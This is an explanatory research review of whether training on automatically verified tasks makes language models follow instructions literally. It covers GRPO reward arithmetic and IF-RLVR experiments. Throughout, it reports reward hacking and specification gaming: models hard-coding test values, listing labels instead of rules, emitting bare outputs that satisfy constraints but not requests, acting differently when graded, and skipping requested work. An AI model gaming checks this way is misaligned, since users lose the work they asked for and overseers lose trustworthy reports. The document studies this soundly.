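# Does training on automatically verifiable tasks make AI models follow instructions more literally?

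## What literal instruction-following means and what the hypothesis predicts

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how text continues from a very large number of examples. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out instructions. Since late 2024, a growing part of this further training has used tasks that another program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Over the same period, developers have described some of their new models as more literal than the old ones. Anthropic, for instance, told users that its model Claude Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally", whereas its predecessors had read them loosely. One hypothesis is that training on automatically graded tasks causes models to follow the literal wording of instructions and stop working out what the user meant.

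The hypothesis is hard to test, partly because people use "literal" for several different behaviours, and a model can become more literal in one while becoming less literal in another.

### Training against a verifier

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier grades each of the model's outputs, and the grade is the reward. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a Python function returning the nth Fibonacci number. The model produces several different outputs, and the verifier runs each one to check whether the function returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. An output that passes every check gets a reward of 1, and any other output gets 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the rewarded ones more probable. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds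 or thousands of times over the same problems.

*F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on one such algorithm, gives the reward for the i-th output $o_i$ as

$$R_i = R_w + (R_c - R_w)\,\mathbb{1}[o_i \text{ is correct}]$$

where $R_c$, the reward for a correct output, is typically 1 and $R_w$, the reward for a wrong one, is 0 or −1. Nothing else about the output enters the formula. An elegant function and an ugly one earn the same, and so do a function that works in general and one that happens to return the right values on the inputs the verifier tries. Some trainers give partial credit for the share of tests passed, which makes the grade finer but leaves it just as blind to whatever the tests omit.

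A verifier can check an output without containing the right answer. For example, a program can count the words in an essay or look for a required keyword. Lambert's group, which coined the term, first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards but dropped the phrase because code and precise instructions often have many correct outputs.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, learns from people's preferences between outputs and then scores new ones. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that both methods train a model to maximize the expected reward of its outputs and differ only in the source of that reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what raters tend to like (quoted in Willison (2024)). But a rater can mark down a pedantic answer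 even if nobody foresaw that kind of pedantry, whereas a verifier can mark down only what its author thought to check. This difference is roughly the intuition behind the hypothesis, though it leaves open whether verifiable rewards make models more or less literal in practice.

By the end of 2025, Karpathy was describing RLVR as the de facto new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). But Lambert notes that models trained heavily with RLVR still go through large amounts of RLHF, so a released model's behaviour is weak evidence about what either method does alone.

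### What people say and what they mean

*Logic and Conversation*, by the philosopher Paul Grice (1975), gives the standard account of how people mean more than they say. It distinguishes what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implicates. Listeners can work out what is implicated because they assume that the speaker is cooperating, that is, contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. When the words alone would not do that, listeners look for a meaning that would.

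In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. She has not said no, but Alan infers it from his question, her reply and the background fact that working is not the same as going to a party. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. Similarly, someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, since a speaker who knew that all of them smoked would ordinarily have said so. This second kind of implicature is cancelable, meaning that the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction.

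Grice's theory concerns statements, while users mostly give models orders. The encyclopedia's entry treats the meaning people convey through orders as similar to implicature but outside Grice's definition. Grice's analogies are closer to what a model does. He wrote that if he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, "rather than two or six". Handing him six would also be a failure, so reading for intent does not always mean doing more. Sometimes what the user most probably meant is exactly what the user wrote.

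A model that gives an instruction a *literal reading* does only what the words say. With an *interpretive reading*, it does what the user most probably meant, inferred from the words, the context and the usual purpose of such a request.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defines the distinction precisely for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file editor. A task has true requirements $R$. The user states requirements $\tilde{R}$, which may be incomplete or mistaken, and the agent works from its own estimate $\hat{R}$. The agent executes the instruction literally when $\hat{R} = \tilde{R}$ throughout the task, whatever it finds in the files. In the paper's running example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has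 usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that understands the request fully and builds what the user asked for will charge customers twice.

### Four behaviours with one name

**(a) Keeping to the stated scope.** The model applies an instruction only to the item named in it and adds no unrequested work. The opposite tendency, scope generalization, is applying the instruction to similar items it does not name. Whether narrow scope counts as a fault depends on the test, so the same habit could raise an agent's score on one test and lower it on another. Liu and colleagues mark an agent down for not meeting unstated requirements. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents underspecified instructions for running software systems and rewards them for staying within scope rather than for finishing.

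**(b) Reading words by their strict meaning.** The model takes "some" to mean "at least one, possibly all" and "or" to mean "one or both", as in formal logic. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by telling a model that a speaker says "Some boys play" and asking whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Yes is the ordinary reading and no is the strict one. Both are permissible, so the test records which reading the model chooses, and neither answer counts as an error.

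**(c) Meeting a constraint and neglecting the request.** The request is the task the user wants done, and a constraint is a stated condition on the output. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation, it wrote one that judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request came with the condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The judges rated this answer 2.00, but the program that checks the constraint gave it full marks.

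**(d) Passing the check against its purpose.** This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls tests and scoring rubrics "proxies for intent, never the intent itself", and a model can learn during training to exploit the gap between the two. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), the task was to find a logical rule behind a set of examples, but the verifier checked only whether the output gave each example its correct label. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule.

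One request can illustrate all four. Suppose a user writes: "Some of the date tests fail. Fix the date parser in invoices.py so that they pass, and explain the cause in exactly three sentences." Suppose also that receipts.py contains a copy of the parser with the same bug, and that all the date tests fail when the model runs them.

| | Literal behaviour | Interpretive behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
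| (a) Scope | Repairs invoices.py and leaves receipts.py broken, without a word about it | Repairs both files, or repairs one and points out the other |
| (b) Word meaning | Treats "all fail" as consistent with "some fail" and carries on | Tells the user that more is broken than the message suggested |
| (c) Constraint | Writes three sentences announcing that the bug is gone | Writes three sentences that explain the cause |
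| (d) Check | Makes the parser return the expected value for each date in the tests | Makes the parser handle dates in general |

A model could write a sound general repair in invoices.py, never mention receipts.py, and explain its work well, which would show only (a). Another could hard-code the test dates in both files, which would show (d) with a generous scope. A third could delete the failing tests, though the user never asked anyone to touch them. In that case (a) and (d) conflict, because the model games the check by doing more than the user's words license. This is one reason to doubt that (d) belongs with the other three.

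Real models can also be literal in one way and not in another. When Kou and colleagues let the open model Qwen3-8B reason before answering, it interpreted "some" and "or" more strictly but understood indirect answers like Barb's better. Anthropic's announcement calling Opus 4.7 literal also quotes a customer who said it was the first model to pass their company's "implicit-need tests", which presumably check whether a model meets needs the user has not stated.

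### The hypothesis as a causal claim

The falsifiable version of the hypothesis is that training a model with RLVR, while changing nothing else, makes it act on the literal reading of an instruction more often. Three predictions follow, and each must name the behaviour it is about, because the evidence could support the hypothesis for (c) and contradict it for (b).

1. *The same model is more literal after RLVR than before it.* Testing this takes saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from immediately before and after the RLVR stage. Yoon and colleagues use such pairs from the openly released OLMo 3 family to study (c). A wider gap between checkpoints invites error. In another open model, Tülu 3, Kou and colleagues found that the strict reading of "some" had arrived during preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, before RLVR began. Anyone who compared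 only the first and last checkpoints would have blamed the wrong stage.
2. *More RLVR has more effect.* Literalness should climb across successive checkpoints of one run. A single jump that further training neither extends nor repeats would fit the hypothesis poorly.
3. *The change carries over to tasks outside the training.* This prediction does most of the work. If trainers reward a model for meeting word limits, it will meet more word limits, and nobody disputes that. The hypothesis becomes interesting if training on mathematics and code alone changes what a model does when someone asks it to tidy up their notes.

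A related claim circulates on AI safety forums. *We need to RL less* argues that heavy reinforcement learning on programming replaces a model's broader values with an obsession with "completing their task", which means doing whatever the model expects the grader to score well. This claim is about (d), and it could be entirely right even if (a) and (b) did not change.

### Rival explanations

Developers may be deliberately training models to follow instructions precisely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide for programmers, states that the company trained that model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which had inferred intent more freely. Two training runs from the same checkpoint would separate this explanation from the hypothesis. The first would use RLVR on mathematics and code, with no instruction-following data. The second would train for precise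 instruction-following on human-written examples, with no verifier. If only the second run produced a more literal model, the cause would be deliberate training for precision rather than automatic grading. The two explanations overlap when developers use RLVR to train for precision, rewarding the share of checkable constraints that an output meets (IF-RLVR). Either explanation could account for a more literal model after such training, so the run on mathematics and code matters most.

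Reasoning before answering may also change how literally a model reads, however it was trained. Kou and colleagues switched Qwen3-8B's reasoning on and off without changing its parameters. With reasoning on, it chose the ordinary "not all" reading of "some" 28.2 percentage points less often, a difference that RLVR cannot directly explain because no training took place in between. RLVR might still contribute indirectly, since heavy reinforcement learning tends to make models write more before they answer, as Lambert observes, and the extra reasoning might then produce the strict reading. Testing a model before and after RLVR, each time with reasoning off and on, would settle this. If a shift appears after RLVR even with reasoning off, the training changed the model's default; if it appears only with reasoning on, the effect depends on reasoning. Reasoning cannot explain every literal model,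 since GPT-4.1 answers without a reasoning step, but RLVR remains possible there because trainers can apply it to such models too.

The third rival explanation is the product around the model. Most products place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types, and its wording strongly affects the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues ran the same models under two system prompts. One told the model to treat the user's instruction as the complete specification, and the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence about what the task required. Under the second prompt, eight leading models met 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points more of the true requirements on their first attempt. OpenAI similarly reports that three short reminders made GPT-4.1 a much more "eager" agent. Someone who finds this year's coding assistant more literal than last year's may therefore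 be seeing the effect of a different system prompt. Running the checkpoints from before and after RLVR under the same prompt removes that explanation. Running both checkpoints under each of Liu and colleagues' prompts would also show whether RLVR changes how much a prompt can affect the model's behavior.

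## Why rewards from automatic checks could push a model either way

Training makes a model more literal if literal outputs pass the automatic check more often than interpretive ones, and less literal if they pass less often.

### One update under three sets of tests

Many RLVR projects use an algorithm named group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, and each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

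$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage. So if an output gets a positive advantage because its code works, the update also reinforces the model's other choices in that output, such as editing one file instead of two.

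Suppose a user asks for validation on a website's signup form but doesn't mention the login form, which accepts the same kinds of bad input. Of eight outputs, four change only the signup form (literal) and four also change the login form (interpretive), so the two kinds differ in scope, behaviour (a). An output earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

In case 1, the tests cover the signup form and the site's existing behaviour. All four literal outputs pass, but two of the interpretive ones break an existing test when they edit the login form. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing output gets an advantage of +0.577 and each failing one gets −1.732. The advantages sum to +2.31 for the literal outputs and −2.31 for the interpretive ones.

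In case 2, hidden tests also submit bad data to the login form. None of the literal outputs pass, but three of the four interpretive ones do. This lead is larger than the one the literal outputs had in case 1.

In case 3, the tests don't cover the login form, and the extra edits don't break anything. Two outputs of each kind fail because of unrelated bugs, so the advantages cancel.

| | Literal outputs that pass | Interpretive outputs that pass | Advantage if passed / failed | Sum for literal | Sum for interpretive |
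| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1: extra edits break tests | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.577 / −1.732 | +2.31 | −2.31 |
| Case 2: hidden tests cover the login form | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +1.291 / −0.775 | −3.10 | +3.10 |
| Case 3: both kinds pass equally often | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +1 / −1 | 0 | 0 |

More generally, if $n_L$ literal outputs pass at rate $p_L$, $n_I$ interpretive outputs pass at rate $p_I$, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, then the literal outputs' advantages sum to

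$$S_L = \frac{n_L\, n_I}{G}\cdot\frac{p_L - p_I}{\sigma}$$

The sign depends only on which kind passes more often. The user's intent affects the calculation only through the tests. Training can reward the interpretive reading only if the model sometimes tries it. In case 2, if the model never edits the login form, $n_I$ and the sum are both zero, however thorough the hidden tests are.

The standard deviation affects the size of the sums but not their sign, so they indicate the direction of the push and only roughly its size. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on how the trainer computes the standard deviation. For the figures above, that calculation used the number of outputs as the divisor, and using one less would give 2.16 and 2.90. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to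 prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. For example, a single interpretive success among eight outputs would get an advantage of +2.65.

The same reasoning applies to the other behaviours. Coding tests will seldom depend on whether "some" excludes "all", so they should have little direct effect on how a model interprets words, behaviour (b). Mathematics problems may well favour the strict reading, since they generally use "or" as it is used in formal logic. A reward based only on meeting constraints does nothing to make the model answer the request, which is behaviour (c).

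### What a real reward adds to the example

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used a reward that contains the pressures of both case 1 and case 2. They trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. On the 1,000 tasks that change an existing codebase, one set of tests checks that old behaviour still works and a hidden set checks the requested change. The reward is

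$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{every existing-behaviour test passes}] \times (\text{share of requested checks passed})$$

An output that meets 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks a single test of existing behaviour scores 0. Under this reward, editing the login form would be risky, because one broken test would lose the credit for the signup form, and the edit would add credit only if a hidden test checked for it.

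Hidden tests reward guessing only if they cover something the prompt leaves out, and these tasks were designed to leave out very little. Their specifications list the requirements in detail, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what must stay unchanged. When the prompt states everything the user wants, literal and interpretive readings lead to the same program.

Such training can teach thoroughness. One task listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth was that two functions be methods of a particular object. The original model wrote working functions but put them elsewhere, and it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed every test. On another task, the original model stopped a web page's layout from jumping around partly by deleting two components that the specification protected, while the trained model kept them. In both cases,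 the trained model followed the wording more closely and the user was better off.

Mehta and colleagues link each new habit to a property of the tasks or the reward. The links are plausible, but the researchers compared one model before and after training, mainly on tasks it solved only after training. Nobody trained a second copy without the penalty for broken tests, or with vaguer specifications. The experiment with vaguer specifications would be more useful here.

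### Whose intentions do hidden tests reward?

Case 2 sometimes rewards interpretive reading. A sensible developer can predict, for example, that a site needs validation on its login form too. But a hidden test might equally require a function name that appears nowhere in the prompt, which a model couldn't infer from the user's purposes.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raises this problem in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), citing an OpenAI audit in which 18.8% of the examined coding tasks had tests for functionality that the prompt did not specify. 1a3orn argues that if a model can pass only by learning what the grader rewards, it will learn to look for the grader and optimize against it. So case 2 teaches a model to guess what the test's author had in mind, which helps users to the extent that their expectations match the author's.

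The same distinction matters for the best-known argument that verifiers make models literal. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes matches each training method with a typical fault. He argues that training on human approval produces flattery, while training on automatic verifiers produces a "literal genie", a model that will do anything that makes it more likely to pass the check. Byrnes does not expect this fault when another language model is the judge, because such a judge reasons in natural language and can roughly follow the common-sense intention of an instruction.

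Byrnes warns that he relies on other people's reports and is not a heavy user of these models. His genie metaphor is also imperfect, because his genie takes the check literally rather than the wish, as the genie of folklore does. In case 2, his genie would edit both forms. His main example, a group of incidents in which models hacked real organizations during tests, concerns specification gaming, behaviour (d), and is weak evidence of how those models interpret their prompts.

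### Does untested behaviour disappear?

A simpler argument for literal drift is that training doesn't teach a model what nobody tests. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist describes an example from daily use of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models are diligent about making code work, but they duplicate code where any experienced programmer would write one shared function. They can explain eloquently why this is bad, but they write the shared function only when told to. He argues that fluency with command-line tools helps a model pass its training tasks, while writing maintainable code apparently does not, or at least not yet, because the training episodes end before anyone has to maintain the code.

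*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes a more general version of the argument. Requirements have always left things out, and human engineers fill the gaps with local knowledge, shared context and professional common sense. The paper argues that we cannot assume AI agents will fill all of these gaps. They also search through possible solutions far faster than people do, so they find the gaps more often.

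Both accounts fit the complaint that models do only what the words say. But "untested behaviour earns nothing" describes case 3, where the update pushes neither way. Training pushes a model towards literalness only if the untested behaviour lowers the expected reward, for example by risking a broken test, as in case 1. Otherwise, a model that started out generous should mostly stay generous, apart from changes caused by other traits that happen to occur in successful outputs.

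The argument also applies more widely than its supporters want, because stated instructions can go untested too. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's later post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), one user describes giving the same open-ended programming tasks to Claude Opus 5 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to research a topic extensively before starting, Sol built something first and then ran a few searches. It finished in 30 minutes, while Opus took 90. The user suspects that a hasty RLVR process taught Sol to satisfy verifiable checks, but allows that Opus may just be better at following these instructions. Under either explanation, Sol did less than it was asked to do. If training makes models neglect whatever goes untested, they should neglect unverifiable instructions as well as unstated wishes, and "literal" would be the wrong word for that behavior.

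The same post also contains evidence against the mechanism. Nostalgebraist reports that Sol is very good at software design, better than its predecessors, even though design is hard to verify and the main difference between the models is supposedly more RLVR. A commenter replied that laboratories commonly have models grade outputs against written rubrics, which could reward good design directly. Nostalgebraist agreed and said he uses "RLVR" for any training that rewards outcomes, regardless of who or what grades them. If the term covers only training graded by a program, neither his complaint about duplicated code nor his praise for Sol can be attributed to RLVR.

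### Training without a real user

Most verifiable tasks involve no person who could answer the model's questions or complain if it did only half of what they wanted. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, 1a3orn builds a three-step argument on this.

A model that has run out of legitimate ideas on a coding task could tell the user that it is stuck. But if the training environment has no user, that message never earns a reward, and only outputs that continue the task do. Over many such tasks, the model learns to keep going instead of saying it is stuck.

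Second, suppose the developer notices and adds tasks on which giving up is correct, such as a request to edit a file that does not exist, which the model can discover quickly. If no task turns out to be impossible only after millions of tokens of work, the model can learn that reporting failure is rewarded only early in a task. This would happen even if the model had initially generalized sensibly from short tasks to long ones, because training on the long tasks would remove that behaviour.

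The third and most original step starts from the many reasons besides giving up to go back to a user. An engineer might say that the request is a bad idea, that three points need clarifying, or that a small departure from the instructions seemed harmless. Different contractors and companies build the training environments, and 1a3orn suspects that their simulated users are often sloppy and rarely agree about which of these responses to reward. No general lesson about users would then fit all the environments. The model's best strategy would be to recognize each environment and behave as its maker wanted, and to carry on with the task when it can't recognize the environment. 1a3orn compares this to RLHF, where raters disagreed about good answers and models settled on vague, inoffensive ones.

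1a3orn says he has "no direct evidence" that simulated users are this inconsistent. The claim could in principle be checked by inspecting developers' environments, but developers have not allowed that kind of inspection. He bets that a handful of people with an unbiased 10 or 20% of a developer's environments could probably find the cause of such misbehaviour within a month or two.

Even if he is right, a model that proceeds without asking won't necessarily read instructions literally. It might leave the login form alone, or it might rewrite the form without saying so. His argument implies that models will stop checking their guesses, which matters most when instructions are underspecified, but the guesses could still be narrow or broad.

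In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a question related to whether better simulated users would help. They trained small Qwen3.5 models to handle shop and booking requests from a simulated customer. To make the customer less informative, they gave each sentence of its replies a probability of up to 0.4 of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. Under GRPO, the larger model, trained with the fully audible customer, completed 53.9% of the shop tasks with that customer and 41.2% with the least audible one. When trained with the least audible customer instead, it did no better with that customer, completing 39.2%. On the booking tasks, a prompt made the models ask five times as often after a gap, but their success rate barely changed.

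The obstacle may be how GRPO assigns credit. It gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, so a turn that asks for a missing date gets as much credit as one that repeats a failed search. Bao and colleagues had the model write down, before each turn, what the task needed and what was still missing. Their algorithm then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation, and gave extra credit to those that led to better results. On the booking tasks with the least audible customer, this raised the smaller model's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%. The new method also began with a short round of supervised training that GRPO did not get, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, because a rival method with the same start reached only 57.9%.

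These customers had said what they wanted but went unheard, unlike a user who never thought to mention the login form. Each main experiment also used one consistent simulator, so the results don't show whether clashing simulators cause the harm 1a3orn describes. They do suggest that making users less forthcoming in training would not be enough on its own.

Other researchers make clarifying questions part of the reward. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses RLVR to train models to ask when a request is underspecified, and warns that rewarding only the final outcome may not teach them to ask consistently or well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds a simulated user to software tasks and bases the reward on which missing details affect success and which questions users can answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from complete specifications, hides parts of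 them, and varies how much the model may ask. So an environment can include a user for the model to question even when a program grades the final result, and whoever builds the environment decides whether to include one.

### What could hold a model back

There are three reasons to doubt a general drift towards literalness. The first is that people who write checks can put intentions into them, as in case 2. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) goes beyond code by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. In case studies, the trained model's reasoning more accurately identified what users wanted, including things they had only implied. A few selected examples are weak evidence, but in these RLVR moved a model away from literalness, contrary to the hypothesis.

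Second, training may not move the model very far. The original GRPO objective subtracts a penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$, where the KL divergence measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the effect for a simplified model with good and bad outputs. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of a bad output and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its value in the reference model, one form of the penalty changes $\ell$ at the rate $-\beta(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which pulls it back more strongly the further it has moved. If we replace bad outputs with literal ones and suppose that the tests push their log-odds up at a constant rate $g$, the log-odds settle at $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + g/\beta$, so the penalty limits the drift but does not remove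 it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how far a model moves during training, whatever the direction. The penalty would therefore restrain a model that was learning to read instructions more generously as much as one learning to read them more literally. Some training setups also omit the penalty, including those used by Mehta and colleagues and in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

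Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its original version even without a KL penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that when a new task has many solutions, training on the model's own current outputs favours those closest to the original model. This kind of training therefore preserves older knowledge and skills better than training on fixed examples does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the same advantage to training on the model's own outputs, not to the KL penalty.

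This is the best theoretical reason to doubt the hypothesis's third prediction, that training on mathematics and code changes how a model tidies up someone's notes. It gives less reason to doubt an effect on coding itself, because if the extra edits keep breaking tests, the nearest solution that passes is still a narrower one. A model could also keep all its knowledge and skills but lose the habit of looking beyond the literal wording of a request. The habits that Mehta and colleagues describe carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks, although all of those involved technical work at a computer.

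Finally, developers usually also train on preferences, and a later stage might undo any literalness that RLVR introduced. In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, Byrnes speculates that after the RLVR stage, experts compare whole pieces of difficult work and choose according to the spirit of what they wanted. That would pull the model back towards ordinary intentions while keeping its new abilities. He later partly retracted the comment, saying he should have discussed training with model judges instead. This may not matter much for literalness, since he expects those judges to follow common-sense intentions too.

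Preference training does not always pull in that direction. The strict reading of "some" that Kou and colleagues found in Tülu 3 appeared during preference tuning. Even when preference training does help, it might help only in some situations. Byrnes expects models trained in both ways to work out from context which kind of grader they probably face, and to act accordingly. Preference training could then make a model considerate in conversation without changing its habits on anything that looks like a graded coding task. A simple test would be to give a model the signup request twice, once as a casual message and once in the format of a benchmark.

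## Experiments that reward models for meeting checkable constraints

Researchers have tested behaviour (c), meeting a constraint while neglecting the request, more directly than the other kinds of literalness. A program can check a word limit and reward the model for keeping to it, and a judge can then rate how well the output answers the request.

### How IF-RLVR works

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe a training method they call IF-RLVR. They took ordinary requests from a public dataset and attached up to six constraints to each, using a list of conflicts to avoid combining contradictory ones. Each constraint comes from a template with blanks to fill in, such as a maximum number of sentences, and each template has a function that checks whether a response meets the constraint. They took 25 templates from IFEval, an older test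 of instruction-following, and wrote 29 more.

One of their prompts asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its daily profit. The answer must also have at least 972 words and six highlighted passages, contain four keywords, and use the word "interview" at least five times. Each of these four constraints has a function that checks it, but no function checks whether the pricing answer is correct. If the constraints are weighted equally, a correct 300-word solution that meets the other three gets 75% of the full reward. One trained model just repeated the keywords and "interview" in bold and never mentioned a price, and this response would get the full reward if it reached 972 words.

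The group trained its models with GRPO, using 16 outputs for each prompt.

Pyatkin and colleagues built a test called IFBench to find out whether models learn to meet constraints in general or only the ones they have practised. Most of its 300 prompts combine a real user's request to a chatbot with constraints from a set of 58 that the training never used. Some of these constraints are plausible, such as putting every field of a data table in double quotes. Others are closer to word games, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

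The group mainly started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, after preference tuning but before its own RLVR stage. IF-RLVR raised the model's score on IFEval from 81.1% to 92.2% and on IFBench from 25.5% to 44.6%. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. The model evidently learned something more general than its training templates.

Both the data and reinforcement learning contributed to this. In a separate comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checking functions to build pairs of outputs, only one of which met every constraint, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. From the same checkpoint, DPO reached 79.67% on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.65%. The same precise data had much less effect here without reinforcement learning, which bears on the rival explanation that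 developers are deliberately training for precision. But they did not report how well the DPO model answered the requests, so the comparison doesn't show whether preference tuning for precision also makes a model neglect them.

### What happens to the answer

The trained Tülu model was worse at ordinary conversation. Its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests with a reference model's. Its scores on school mathematics (84.3 to 83.2) and general knowledge (68.7 to 66.4) fell much less. The model had kept most of its abilities but used them less when it answered people.

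Yoon and colleagues measured this loss of response quality in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the same Tülu checkpoint. They trained the models on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each and tested them on IFBench. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated from 1 to 10 how well each output answered the request, without seeing the constraint. On average, IF-RLVR raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93% and lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five settings.

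In one example, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The original model defined all four but ignored the format. After IF-RLVR, the model put "!?!?" in front of each of the four words and defined none of them.

The lower ratings may only show that the model obeyed, because some constraints make a good answer impossible. At least two of the 58 IFBench constraints tell the model not to answer the request, for instance by having it repeat the request with the first word changed. Three of the 29 new training constraints do much the same, so on those prompts the training correctly rewards the model for leaving the request unanswered. Other constraints allow an answer but would make it hard for even the best writer to explain anything, such as requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

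The objection fails for prompts on which the model met the constraint both before and after training. The original model had already met the constraint on these prompts while giving its usual answer, yet quality fell by an average of 1.26 points after training. One such prompt was to explain what a Python function does without using any word more than five times. The original model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint and received 7 out of 10. The trained model's entire answer was "config", which also met the constraint but received 1.

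On prompts where the model failed the constraint before training and met it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some of that loss may have been unavoidable. The largest losses came with constraints on individual words, where the models had done worst before training and improved most. Answers to these prompts also became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, the average answer from the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

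The AlpacaEval result suggests that the neglect spreads beyond the kind of prompt used in training, since AlpacaEval requests come without added constraints. Yoon and colleagues also used three tests in which judges apply written rubrics covering style, content and usefulness as well as format. These tests give nine scores for each of the five settings, and IF-RLVR improved on the original model in only 14 of these 45 comparisons. For the Tülu model, the score for format and length rose from 51.43 to 55.35, but the score for meaning-related constraints, such as a required style, fell from 60.80 to 56.43, and the score for useful and factual answers fell from 58.89 to 49.99.

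These figures show that the trained models became better at following constraints a program can check and often worse at following the rest of the prompt. "Literal" is an awkward name for this, because a user who asks for a particular style has stated a constraint as explicitly as one who asks for 200 words, and a literal reader would respect both.

The damage also varied between settings. Nine of the 14 improvements came from the two settings with reasoning, and six of those nine came from the larger Qwen3 model. Reasoning may help a model satisfy a constraint without making its answer worse. But the settings with reasoning also used a higher learning rate and allowed much longer outputs, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning caused the difference.

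### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the neglect with a short derivation. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an output. A good output is one that is probable given both the request and the constraints. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to a product of two terms:

$$p(y \mid x)\cdot p(c \mid y, x)$$

The remaining factor is the same for every output, so the best output is the one that maximizes

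$$\log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The term $\log p(c \mid y,x)$ is high when the output meets the constraints, and $\log p(y \mid x)$ is high when the output would be a likely answer to the request alone. The IF-RLVR reward, $r_{\text{ver}} = k/n$ for an output that meets $k$ of its $n$ constraints, is a substitute for the first term. The reward does not include the request $x$, so it has no counterpart to the second term. "Config" meets its constraint perfectly, but a model given only the request would almost never give that answer.

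The measurements are consistent with this account. To estimate the missing term, the group gave the original model each request without its constraint and calculated the average log-probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. For the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning, IF-RLVR lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, so the probability of a typical token fell from about 22% to about 0.3%.

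Training included a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 brought response quality back to its original 3.98 but left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, hardly above the 22.22% the model started with.

Adding the missing term directly to the reward also fails. When Yoon and colleagues gave a bonus that grew with the answer's likelihood, the model learned to write long, repetitive text because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell to 1.91.

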